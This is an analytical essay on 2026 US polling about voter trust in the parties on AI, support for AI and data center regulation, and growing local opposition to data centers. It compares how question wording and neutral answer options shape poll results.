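The 43 percent figure comes from the same SSRS interviews as the 76 percent who opposed a local data center. Later weighting to the vote count probably changed each figure by at most one percentage point.

Either party could have been ahead, or the two could have tied, because the 43 percent figure doesn't show how the remaining voters split. Those voters include people who trusted Democrats, Republicans or, if the questionnaire allowed it, both.

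The survey does show that distrust extended well beyond people with no party. In ABC News' tables for the same survey, only 8 percent of voters leaned toward neither party. Even if all of them trusted neither party on AI, at least 35 percent of voters (43 − 8) belonged to or leaned toward a party they did not trust on AI. That is at least 38 percent of those with a party attachment (35 / 92).

Almost all the voters who trusted neither party on AI still voted for one of them. Only about 2 percent of voters chose a House candidate from outside the two parties, so roughly 41 percent or more voted for a party they did not trust on AI. Many people were voting on something other than AI. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the Democrats' supporters as united against Trump but divided over the issues that mattered most. In July, a Pew Research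 Center survey had already found that 42 percent of registered voters, and 81 percent of Democrats, thought of their vote as one against Trump (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

### What happens when a poll offers "neither"

In other polls, 18 to 63 percent of people did not pick a party on AI, and much of that variation probably comes from differences in the answer choices.

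Pew, a nonpartisan organization, asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on various policies and counted "neither party" as an answer. On AI, 51 percent agreed with neither. In the polling firm YouGov's undated table *Party Handling of Issues*, people could avoid naming a party by answering "both about the same" or "not sure".

The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports a May online survey of 1,010 registered voters that offered only "Democrats", "Republicans" and "Not sure" as answers. In a September *New York Times*/Siena poll, Republicans had a two-point edge on AI, within the margin of error (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, Axios, 2026).

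| Poll on AI | Democrats | Republicans | Named no party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey Center, May | 38% | 37% | 25% (not sure) |
| Pew, July | 22% | 23% | 51% (neither) |
| *New York Times*/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% (all other answers) |
| YouGov, undated | 18% | 20% | 30% (about the same), 33% (not sure) |

The parties are within two points of each other in every row, while the share naming no party more than triples from the lowest to the highest. Democrats get 18 more points in the *Times* poll than in Pew's, and Republicans get 19 more. When a poll does less to encourage the answer "neither", many people who would have given it seem to pick a party instead, and they seem to split about evenly. The comparison is rough, since Pew asked all adults whom they agreed with and the *Times* asked voters whom they trusted.

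They need not always divide evenly. Suppose $N$ percent of people choose "neither" when a poll offers it. Without that option, a fraction $f$ of them would name a party, and a fraction $s$ of those would name the Democrats. Removing the option changes the Democratic lead by

$$fN(2s-1)$$

Suppose 60 percent of the voters who trusted neither party would name one if the poll didn't offer "neither" as an answer. If they split evenly, the Democrats' lead would stay the same. If 60 percent of them chose the Democrats, the lead would grow by about five points. So a poll that offers "neither" and one that doesn't can show different parties ahead, even with the same respondents on the same day.

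Many people who pick a party on AI seem to pick the one they usually support. In the *Times* poll, Democrats led on AI by 32 points among voters aged 18 to 29, and Republicans led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. Pew's July figures for the House vote show a similar pattern, with Democrats ahead by 23 points among voters under 30 and Republicans ahead by 5 among those aged 50 to 64. Age may also affect what people want from AI policy, so party loyalty may not fully explain these gaps. Still, a poll that makes people choose between the parties probably overstates how many have a real opinion about the parties' AI policies.

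### Trust on data centers is a different question

The Rainey Center asked separately about data centers and found the parties tied at 38 percent. In a survey of this size, the margin of error on the gap between two answers is nearly six points, so either party could have led by several points on either question.

The Rainey survey also tested arguments for data centers, and its report recommends ways to win support for building them. If the question numbers follow the order of the interview, respondents heard favorable statements about water recycling and community benefits before the questions about party trust. They also heard that President Trump had announced a pledge requiring technology companies to build their own power plants to avoid affecting residents' electricity prices. Hearing about the pledge could have raised trust in Republicans a little.

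A survey of voters in battleground districts found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers by Election Day, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Hart Research, a Democratic polling firm, conducted the survey for Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy. According to Climate Power, neither party had an edge in August. The group calls the survey an exit poll, but it is separate from the one that SSRS ran for the networks.

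Climate Power had a stake in the result. Its founders were the Sierra Club, the League of Conservation Voters and the advocacy arm of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and by July it was advising candidates to talk about pollution from data centers, as Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026) reported. Hart's pollsters wrote that Climate Power and three allied groups had hired them for an earlier survey to learn which messages "can help Democratic candidates win in November" (Garin and Campbell's *Building Energy Affordability into Campaigns’ Messaging* (2026)). A big lead on data centers supports Climate Power's advice to candidates, and the public learned of the 21-point lead from its memo.

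At least one other result in that memo seems to come from a question that invites criticism of Republicans. By 56 to 20 percent, battleground voters agreed that Trump and Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people. If Hart asked this before asking which party was better on data centers, that order could have widened the Democratic lead.

Still, I don't think the sponsor explains the whole 21-point lead. In June, Hart found Democrats ahead by only six points in the House vote across 51 competitive districts, so if the November districts were similar, the lead on data centers went well beyond ordinary party support. Advertising is a plausible cause. Climate Power, citing the advertising tracker AdImpact, counted $311 million in advertisements mentioning AI data centers, of which Democrats paid for $234 million and Republicans for $71 million. Voters in contested races heard far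 more from Democrats on the subject, and a lead could have grown there between August and November without appearing nationally.

None of this conflicts with CNN's finding that 43 percent of voters trusted neither party to handle AI. Voters can prefer one party on where to put data centers but trust neither to deal with AI's effects on jobs or safety. A party can also lead by a wide margin on a question even when many voters choose neither. In a hypothetical poll where 41 percent preferred Democrats, 20 percent preferred Republicans and 39 percent chose neither, Democrats would lead by 21 points.

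### General distrust of both parties

Voters had a low opinion of both parties in 2026. In late September, AP and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 1,766 registered voters. Only about 2 in 10 thought "able to solve important problems" described the Democratic Party extremely or very well, and about as many thought so of the Republicans (Beaumont and Sanders's *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party* (2026)). In May, New York Times/Siena (2026) found large majorities dissatisfied with both parties, even as Democrats led by 11 points in the race for Congress.

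If this were the whole explanation, people should reject both parties about as often on other issues as on AI. They did not in Pew's July survey, which asked the same people about twelve policy areas. Daniller and colleagues' *Appendix* (2026) gives the results:

| Policy area | Agreed with neither party |
|---|---|
| AI | 51% |
| Budget deficit | 33% |
| Healthcare; foreign policy | 28% |
| Military force; gay, lesbian and transgender people | 27% |
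| Crime; the economy; education | 25% |
| Abortion; environment and climate | 24% |
| Immigration | 21% |

The average for the eleven other areas is 26 percent, so general distrust may account for about half of Pew's 51 percent for AI, and something particular to AI for the rest. The proportions could be different in the exit poll, because midterm voters tend to be more partisan than adults in general, which would make them less likely to reject both parties on any issue.

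Some AP-NORC results suggest a bigger role for general distrust. On the cost of living, 38 percent of registered voters thought the Democrats would be better and 27 percent thought the Republicans would. The other 35 percent preferred neither, which is not far below the 43 percent who trusted neither party on AI. But that 35 percent may include people who thought both parties would do equally well, and the AP-NORC question may have encouraged more people to say so than the exit poll did. Pew's comparison is stronger evidence because Pew asked the same people about every issue at the same time, with the same answer options.

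General distrust also doesn't seem to have been growing in the year before the election. Cygnal (2025), a Republican polling firm, reported in September 2025 that voters had become more than twice as likely since May to trust neither party on the issues. However, Pew's neither-party figures barely changed between September 2025 and July 2026. In seven of the eight areas Pew covered both times, the figure moved by no more than a point, and on the budget deficit it fell by four. Cygnal (2026) found in June that 18 percent trusted neither party on wasteful spending, and thought that high enough to point out to Republicans as an opportunity. Offering "neither" as an answer clearly isn't enough by itself to produce a figure in the forties.

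### Unclear and divided party positions

If voters could not tell what the parties stood for on AI, an unusually high share should trust neither party on it, many people should be unsure, and the share trusting neither should be lowest on issues where the parties are easiest to tell apart. Pew's results fit the first and third predictions. The share trusting neither party is highest on AI, followed by the deficit, which both parties have run up in office. It is lowest on immigration, where the parties have spent a decade on opposite sides.

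YouGov's table fits the second explanation. On AI, 33 percent were not sure which party did a better job, compared with 14 percent on the economy and 17 percent on foreign policy. Another 30 percent thought the parties were about the same on AI, compared with 19 percent on the economy and 16 percent on foreign policy. A poll that offered only "neither" would probably group many of these people together, although not knowing what the parties propose is different from knowing and disliking both.

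Voters' confusion was reasonable, because neither party was united on AI. Rothschild described Trump's approach as "all-gas, no-brakes" and other Republicans' views as more nuanced. Trump was attacking people who warned of an AI catastrophe the same week the *Times* poll came out. Republicans were also divided on data centers, as Governor Abbott's pause in Texas showed. Democrats called AI an urgent problem but had no shared plan.

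Even the groups that wanted Democrats to campaign on data centers did not settle which policy the party should support. In August, Climate Power sent the party's national and campaign committees a memo urging them to use the issue. According to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026), the memo said that Democrats could still debate whether to pursue "real, enforced guardrails" or a temporary moratorium. The two policies would affect people living next to a proposed site very differently.

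In the *Times* poll, AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. Democrats led by 7 points on the economy and on immigration, by 8 on the cost of living and by 10 on the deficit. If people with no view on AI had named the party they preferred on other issues, Democrats should have led on AI too. Perhaps voters could easily identify Trump's position, while Democrats had no single position to trust. The Republican lead could also be chance, since it was within the margin of error, but the gap between AI and the other issues is probably too large to be chance alone.

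Data centers offer a partial test of whether clearer positions lead voters to choose a side, because during the campaign many Americans came to see Republicans as the party for building data centers and Democrats as the party for blocking them. In Hart's polling, neither party had an advantage in August and Democrats led in November, as one would expect if clearer positions have this effect. However, the shift comes from one sponsor's polling in districts full of Democratic advertisements, which weakens the test.

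Alternatively, voters may have understood the parties well enough but wanted something neither offered, such as stricter regulation. That would also produce a high neither-party share on AI, but with fewer people unsure. The YouGov results suggest that both kinds of voter were common.

### Industry money

Some of the industry's political money was openly bipartisan. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money directly to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers that included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes having AI laws that differ from state to state, and its affiliated committees support friendly candidates in both parties.

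A voter who knew this might well conclude that neither party would stand up to the industry. Johnson (2026) wrote in the *Time* opinion article *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters did not trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's interest. That distrust could easily spread to politicians who benefit from the companies' money.

But if bipartisan donations were enough to turn people against both parties, they should do so on other issues too. Drug companies and health insurers have funded both parties for decades, and in Pew's survey only 28 percent agreed with neither party on healthcare. AI money might have had a larger effect if it was newer and had attracted more attention, but a large share of voters would still have had to know about it, and many probably didn't. Committees with names like Leading the Future are harder to notice than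 Trump's electricity pledge, which data center developers signed publicly with the White House, and only 9 percent of respondents in the Rainey survey had heard that developers had signed it.

Voters also saw the Republican Party as closer to wealthy interests. In the AP-NORC poll, about 6 in 10 thought "focused on helping rich and powerful people" described the Republicans extremely or very well, and about 3 in 10 thought so of the Democrats. Yet on AI, Republicans were level with the Democrats or slightly ahead in every poll in the table above. They should have been well behind if closeness to rich donors were the main reason for distrust on the issue.

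*Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), an Intercept article, presents the election as a revolt against "tech oligarchs", in which people voted for candidates and ballot measures that would block data centers. This may be true of some voters, but those who picked candidates for that reason must have thought that at least those candidates would resist the industry. The revolt therefore doesn't explain why so many voters trusted neither party.

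Money could have mattered indirectly. A politician who hopes for the industry's support, or fears its advertisements, has a reason to stay vague about AI, and vagueness makes it harder for voters to tell the parties apart. Voters would then answer "neither" partly because of donations they had never heard of. Polls of voters can't detect this, so evidence would have to come from the candidates, for example if those the super PACs supported or threatened said less about AI regulation than similar candidates they left alone.

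## What did voters want government to do about AI and data centers?

Many voters trusted neither party on AI, but most still wanted the government to do more about it. In an October survey by the University of Southern California (USC), 76 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 78 percent thought it was doing too little to regulate data centers. Other 2026 polls also found that majorities wanted more regulation. People agreed less on how strict the rules should be and what the public should give up to get them.

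### The USC survey

Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin report the results in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), which USC published the day before the election. USC polled 2,980 people through the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative panel, for a podcast about AI, data centers and trust. The sample, unlike the exit poll's, includes people who didn't vote.

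| Government is doing too little to regulate | AI | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 76% | 78% |
| Democrats | 86% | 88% |
| Independents and others | 72% | 73% |
| Republicans | 68% | 69% |
| People who use AI daily | 73% | 73% |

If about 1,000 respondents were Republicans, their figures have a margin of error of at least three points, which still leaves a clear majority of Republicans. The gap between the parties is 18 or 19 points, smaller than the 25-point gap on local data centers in the exit poll.

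Daily AI users were almost as likely to want more regulation of AI as people who never used it, with a gap of only three points. Support was highest, at 84 percent, among people who used AI less than once a month. Regional differences were also small, with support ranging from 73 percent in the South to 80 percent in the West.

The report seems to have swapped two figures for older people. It gives 77 percent as the share who want more regulation of data centers and 79 percent as the share who want more regulation of AI. But it also gives 75 percent of Gen Z and Millennials as wanting more regulation of data centers, and two groups at 75 and 77 percent can't average to the overall figure of 78 percent. Switching the two figures for older people makes the totals for both questions work.

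People who answered "too little" wanted the government to do more, but the answer doesn't show how much more. It also doesn't show which government they wanted to act, since "the government" could mean Congress, a state or a county board.

On the development of data centers, 71 percent of respondents did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest, and 59 percent did not trust the national government at all. Since 78 percent wanted more regulation of data centers, at least 37 percent (78 + 59 − 100) wanted it despite having no trust in the national government on the subject. Perhaps they hoped that states or towns would do the regulating, or they distrusted the companies even more.

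### Why "more regulation" is easy to support

Pollsters who worded the question differently also found that most voters supported regulation. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74 percent favored having a bipartisan government agency regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* put support for government regulation at nearly two-thirds in September. In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted new rules and thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

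Almost anyone who is unhappy with the current rules can agree to such questions. A simple model shows how support can shrink once a poll names a particular rule. Put regulation on a scale from 0 to 10, with the current rules at $s$. A person whose preferred level is $x$ will say there is too little regulation whenever $x$ is greater than $s$. But if people choose whichever option is closer to what they want, they will prefer a new rule at level $r$ to the current rules only when

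$$x>\frac{s+r}{2}$$

Most voters can want more regulation even if a large majority would oppose a strict rule. In an invented example, the current rules are at 2 on a scale where higher numbers are stricter. Of 100 people, 24 prefer 2 or lower, 40 prefer 4, 20 prefer 5 and 16 prefer 10. If people support a new rule only when it is closer to their preference than the current rules are, all 76 who want more regulation would support a rule at 4, but only 36 would support one at 7 and only 16 would support one at 10.

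Some fairly strict rules were popular, however. NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago polled 3,424 adults in July. According to Labow's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026), most people in both parties supported making data centers pay for electric grid upgrades, making them use clean energy, and limiting the number of new ones. Such a limit could mean anything from a generous cap to a near-ban.

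After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked a vaguer question about which industries Democrats should crack down on. Respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to an account that Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave in a *Newsweek* webinar on 10 November, reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

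This ranking is unflattering for the AI industry, but it is weak evidence about what policies people wanted. The question was worded as if Democrats should crack down on some industry, so the answers rank industries without showing how many people wanted a crackdown at all. "Crack down" could also mean a fine, a new tax or a ban.

### A binding pledge and community benefits agreements

The Rainey Center's May survey asked about more specific measures, including Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The developers who signed it on 4 March promised to pay the full cost of the new power generation they need, but the pledge is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court.

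Sixty-one percent wanted Congress to turn the pledge into binding federal law, 15 percent thought the voluntary version was enough, and 24 percent were not sure. Respondents had no way to reject both options for reasons such as wanting no new data centers or no new federal law. The question also didn't mention any drawback of a law, such as slower construction. The result is therefore good evidence that voters preferred an enforceable promise to an unenforceable one, but it doesn't show that 61 percent would back a particular bill.

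More people wanted the law (61 percent) than supported the pledge itself (56 percent). The mention of Trump in the question may help explain this, because Democrats were the least supportive group, although they are usually keener on regulation:

| Rainey Center, May | All voters | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the Ratepayer Protection Pledge | 56% | 46% | 55% | 65% |
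| Put local concerns first, even if more data centers go overseas | 48% | 55% | 50% | 39% |
| Make it easier to build in the US, even if local power demand rises | 28% | 22% | 18% | 39% |

The survey also asked about community benefits agreements, contracts in which a developer promises a community something in return for building there. The survey described agreements that would require the operator to commit, before construction began, to local hiring, better infrastructure and payments to the community. Sixty-six percent of voters supported requiring such agreements, and 35 percent of voters supported it strongly.

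Voters could want the town to get something if a data center went ahead, whether they welcomed the project or would rather block it, so this result does not show that 66 percent would accept one on those terms.

Both ideas put the burden on companies, and fewer voters chose the stricter side when the downside fell on the country instead. Only 48 percent wanted to put local worries about electricity and water first if that meant more data centers overseas. That was still 20 points more than the share who wanted to make it easier to build in the US, up from a 10-point lead in February. Republicans split evenly, and voters who called themselves very conservative were the only ideological group to favor making it easier to build in the US.

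Competition with China, which the Trump administration cited as a reason not to slow AI down, seems to have had limited influence on voters' views about data centers. When voters ranked seven priorities for data center policy, only 10 percent put beating China in AI first, and 36 percent put it last. Protecting local land, water and natural resources was the most common first choice, at 22 percent.

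*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums, or temporary bans on new data centers, weakened if companies agreed to pay the related electricity costs and limit the local environmental damage. Some of the support for a moratorium therefore seems to have come from people who wanted better terms from the companies.

### Slowing down or pausing AI

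Pausing AI development is a different proposal from pausing data center construction, though one could slow the other. In late September, AP and NORC asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Sixty-four percent said it was too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76 to 54 percent (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI, close to the exit poll's 43 percent.

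*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower figure from another September poll, in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Different answer choices or the difference between voters and all adults could explain the gap.

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it. CNBC's October poll included a direct question about a pause, and Political Wire quotes the results for MAGA supporters. About 55 percent of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent wanted a pause. Both answers are compatible with new rules, so choosing continued development did not mean opposing regulation.

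These figures don't represent all voters. MAGA supporters are Trump's most loyal followers, and Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Support for a pause was probably higher in the rest of the electorate, especially among Democrats. The AP-NORC result doesn't show how much higher, because a person who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want companies to test their models for longer.

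### Opposing a local site while wanting AI to continue

The CNBC poll also shows that many MAGA supporters wanted AI development to continue but did not support a data center near home, which might look inconsistent. Fifty-five percent wanted development to continue and 29 percent favored a nearby data center, so at least 26 percent (55 − 29) wanted the first without supporting the second. That is nearly half of those who wanted development to continue, though some of them may have had no opinion about a nearby site rather than opposing it.

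These views are compatible because a data center's noise, land use and water demand affect people nearby, while the AI it runs is available to people anywhere. Eriech Tapia, a Republican from Arlington, Virginia, told AP that data centers help keep the country competitive but that their electricity use was worrying. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) cites a Pew analysis that found 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas but most new ones are planned for rural areas. Rural residents could therefore face more of these problems than before without getting any more use out of AI than people in cities.

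Many people who find AI useful also want rules for it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told AP that she uses AI to create assignments and wants the government to protect children and privacy. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 53 percent of voters used an AI tool at least weekly, and that 81 percent thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The second question combines two policies, so a voter who cared only about jobs would also have called the plan essential or important.

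ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) also shows this split. In an October poll, 50 percent of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but only 42 percent said it was good for society, so at least 8 percent thought it was good for them but not for society. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that most Americans used AI at least once a day and that most wanted to slow or halt data center construction.

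People who already use services that rely on data centers may also see no need to build more of them. Buchanan told the *Newsweek* webinar that explaining how data centers support GPS navigation and Netflix did little to persuade some focus group participants, who replied that those services already worked fine.

Researchers disagree about how much of the opposition to data centers is opposition to AI. Brookings treats data centers as an outlet for broader fears about AI, including lost jobs and a lack of control over technology. *What's in It for Me?*, a report from the center-left think tank Third Way, concludes that opposition has more to do with anger at large corporations and government. Most of its participants were open to a data center if they believed their community would get the promised benefits. The USC figures on distrust and the preference for binding promises in the Rainey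 survey both fit Third Way's explanation well. But people can distrust the companies because of what they expect AI to do, so both explanations may be partly right.

The combination of views is harder for a whole country to sustain than for one person. If nearly every community refuses a data center, companies have to build overseas, build in the few places that agree, or build less. Voters in the Rainey survey who put local concerns first, even if data centers went overseas, had at least considered the first of these outcomes.

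### Federal, state or local rules

In the Rainey survey, 48 percent of voters wanted the community to have the main say, through a public vote, on whether a data center gets built, while 9 percent wanted the federal government to have the main say. The remaining 43 percent chose local officials or the state, or were not sure.

This is compatible with the 61 percent who wanted a federal law on electricity costs, because the two questions were about different powers. At least 52 percent of voters (61 − 9) wanted Congress to make the pledge binding without giving the federal government the main say over where companies build. Congress could set a minimum standard for what developers pay and leave decisions about each site to local voters.

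Regulating AI itself is harder to divide in this way, because companies offer the same models across the country. At the *Newsweek* webinar, Nick Penniman of the political reform group Issue One called for product liability rules and a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thought existing liability law could address some specific harms but not an existential risk from AI, and he also pointed to testing before release and incident reporting. Voters who wanted these measures and voters who wanted lower electricity bills or a community benefits agreement could all tell a pollster that there was too little regulation, even though the measures would not lower bills and the agreement would not make AI models safer.

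Voters could support a bipartisan national agency, as 74 percent did, and still want states to be free to keep or pass stricter laws. The super PAC Leading the Future, by contrast, wanted to avoid rules that differ from state to state. The word "bipartisan" probably also made the agency more attractive to voters who distrusted both parties, since it implied that neither would control the agency alone.

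## Why do polls give different figures for local opposition, and how fast did it grow?

In most surveys that asked the same question more than once, local opposition grew by about 2.5 to 3 percentage points a month between early 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Comparing figures from different pollsters is much less informative. In March 2026, Gallup found 71 percent of US adults opposed to a data center in their area, while a survey that finished the same month found 49 percent. The main reason for the gap is probably that Gallup made people choose a side.

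### Surveys that repeated a question

At the start of 2026, 37 percent of Americans supported a new data center within three miles of home and 28 percent opposed one, according to Politico's online poll of 2,093 adults (Plautz and Marshall 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). By October, opposition had reached 50 percent, according to the Politico article that the Governors' Wind Energy Coalition reposted.

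Other pollsters measured similar increases. Emerson College Polling found that opposition among likely voters rose from 42 percent in December 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) goes back furthest, to March 2025, when 26 percent of registered voters opposed construction in their local area. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* track opposition over shorter periods.

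| Survey | Earlier figure | Later figure | Average rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) | 3.0 points |
| Emerson College Polling, in or near community | 42% (December 2025) | 63% (July 2026) | 3.0 points |
| Politico, within 3 miles | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) | 2.4 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, local area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | 3.0 points |
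| Rasmussen Reports, own community | 52% (July 2026) | 57% (November 2026) | 1.3 points |

The smaller increase in Rasmussen's surveys could mean that opposition grew more slowly after July, but the evidence is weak. Each survey has a margin of error of 3 points, and the difference between two surveys has a margin of about 4, so a 5-point rise is only just distinguishable from chance.

Many of the new opponents seem to have taken no side before. In Emerson's survey, support fell by only 6 points while the neutral share fell from 25 to 10 percent. Change Research, which started nine months earlier, recorded a bigger drop in support for local construction, from 51 percent to about 25, while the share taking neither side fell from 23 percent to about 10.

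Many people were probably open to changing their minds because they knew little about data centers. According to Change Research, most voters in early 2025 had heard little or nothing about data centers being built in their communities. Even in January 2026, about a quarter of Politico's respondents didn't know what a data center was or misidentified its main function. Some thought it was a place for the public to play virtual reality games.

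Change Research found that opposition to building data centers anywhere in the country rose 39 points, from 14 to 53 percent. Opposition to building them in the respondent's local area was always higher but rose by the same amount, so the growth was not only a reaction to nearby projects.

### Six figures from 2026

| Survey | Date | Population | Distance named | Neutral answer offered? | Opposed |
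|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 1,000 adults | "In your area" | No | 71% |
| UMass | August | 1,000 adults | Own community | Apparently; about 24% took neither side | 65% |
| CNBC | October | Voters | Within 10 miles of home | Apparently; 16% of Democrats took neither side | 63% |
| Politico | October | Adults | Within 3 miles of home | Yes | 50% |
| Exit polls | Up to 3 November | About 80,000 midterm voters | Own community | Probably not | 76% |
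| Rasmussen Reports | 15–17 November | 1,045 likely voters | Own community | Unclear; 8% took neither side | 57% |

Opposition probably did not fall from March to October, jump by 26 points for the election, or fall by 19 points in the following two weeks, as the table would suggest if read from top to bottom.

### The effect of a neutral answer

*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) gives the full text of Gallup's question, which had four possible answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Annenberg also asked about the respondent's area, but people could say they neither supported nor opposed new data centers. About 30 percent took neither side in its February–March survey.

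Suppose that $O$ percent of people are opposed when a poll offers a neutral answer and $U$ percent choose neither side. If a fraction $f$ of that neutral group would choose "oppose" when made to pick, a poll without the neutral answer would find

$$O+fU$$

percent opposed. Annenberg's 49 percent would become Gallup's 71 if about three-quarters of its neutral group leaned against data centers (49 + 0.73 × 30 ≈ 71). That is plausible, though Gallup's question also mentioned AI, which may explain a little of the difference.

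The formula also gives a range for what other surveys could have found if they had made everyone choose:

| Survey | Opposed | Neither side | Possible opposition if everyone chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 25% | 61–86% |
| UMass, August | 65% | 24% | 65–89% |
| Emerson College Polling, July | 63% | 10% | 63–73% |
| Rasmussen Reports, November | 57% | 8% | 57–65% |

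The Annenberg row is especially useful because the same firm, SSRS, conducted both that survey and the exit poll. It found 61 percent opposed in the summer and 76 percent in November. If 60 percent of the summer's neutral group would have chosen "oppose" without a neutral option, the difference in answer choices could explain the whole 15-point gap. But some people probably did change their minds, since opposition had been rising quickly.

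Strong opposition varies much less between polls than total opposition. It was 48 percent in Gallup's survey and 44 percent in Annenberg's summer survey, although their totals were ten points apart. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) used nearly the same question as Gallup in June but added "no opinion" as an answer, and 45 percent were strongly opposed. A Decision Desk poll that TechRadar (2026) describes also found 45 percent. People with strong views usually give them even when they can avoid answering, so strong opposition is probably the best number to compare across pollsters.

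In the Virginia survey, it seems that more weak supporters than weak opponents chose the extra answer. About 17 percent favored a local data center, compared with 27 percent in Gallup's survey, while total opposition was only six points lower. But the surveys were three months apart, so some of the difference in support may be due to people changing their minds.

Rasmussen's result is harder to explain. Counting everyone who took neither side as opposed would raise its total to only 65 percent. A sample with too many Republicans can't explain the rest of the gap by itself, because 62 percent of Republicans in the exit poll were opposed. Rasmussen and Emerson also differed by 11 points in July, when both asked likely voters about their communities. Differences in how the two firms find respondents may be the reason, but their published figures aren't enough to tell.

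### How nearness changes the answer

In the Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, which New Jersey Globe (2026) reported on 28 October, 65 percent opposed a data center in their own town and 40 percent opposed data centers across the country. About half of that 25-point gap was the difference between opposition to data centers in the state and opposition to one in the respondent's town.

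A second New Jersey survey that month found a smaller effect. Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *More Than Half of New Jerseyans Say Data Center Costs Outweigh Benefits* (2026) reported that 62 percent of residents opposed a data center in the state, 64 percent in a neighboring county and 72 percent in their own town. Most people apparently viewed a data center in a neighboring county much as they viewed one elsewhere in the state.

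In the Rutgers survey, strong opposition rose from 39 percent for a data center in New Jersey to 54 percent for one in the respondent's town. That 15-point increase was larger than the 10-point increase in total opposition. Some people who already opposed a data center in the state opposed it more strongly when it was close to home, and a figure for total opposition doesn't show that change.

A University of Maryland, Baltimore County poll found that more than three-quarters of Maryland voters opposed new data centers both in the state and in their own communities, according to CBS News' *more than 75% of Maryland voters oppose new data centers* (2026). Proximity may therefore add little to opposition in Maryland, since few voters are left who could object only to a local data center.

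Even within a community, more people oppose construction when it is closer to their home. In Change Research's April survey, 65 percent opposed it in their local area and 73 or 74 percent opposed it on property near their home. Politico's three-mile question produced the lowest of the six figures in the table, although distance alone would predict one of the highest. Its neutral answer, which 36 percent of respondents chose in January, is probably a large part of the reason.

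In Politico's January poll, 53 percent of people who lived within a mile of a data center supported building another nearby, compared with 31 percent of those who lived at least 20 miles away. Plautz and Marshall suggest that city residents were more used to data centers. People who minded the noise may also have moved away, or some respondents may have misidentified the building near them.

### Voters, adults and the purpose of the building

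Polls of voters may find more opposition than polls of all adults, because voters tend to have more education. Emerson found that 79 percent of people with postgraduate degrees were opposed, compared with 37 percent of those with a high school degree. But Gallup found no meaningful difference by education, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Voters in November 2026 also leaned Democratic, which would raise opposition in the exit poll somewhat.

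Poll results can also depend on how the question describes a data center's purpose, although more for national questions than for local ones. In April, Change Research told some respondents that data centers power technologies such as AI and told others only that they store and process data. National opposition was 55 percent when the question mentioned AI and 51 percent when it didn't, while local opposition hardly differed. An August survey for ITIF (2026), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, found majority support for building data centers for online banking or video streaming, but less support for building them to train AI models.

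Politico's January poll showed a larger effect when it named President Trump. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris, support for building more data centers across the country fell from 49 to 28 percent when the question described the plan as Trump's push to develop AI. That wording added both Trump and AI, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

### Why figures from different questions do not form a trend

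A poll result combines what people think with the effect of how the pollster asked. If $T$ is the true level of opposition and $q$ is the effect of the question and the sample, the apparent change between poll A and a later poll B is

$$(T_B-T_A)+(q_B-q_A)$$

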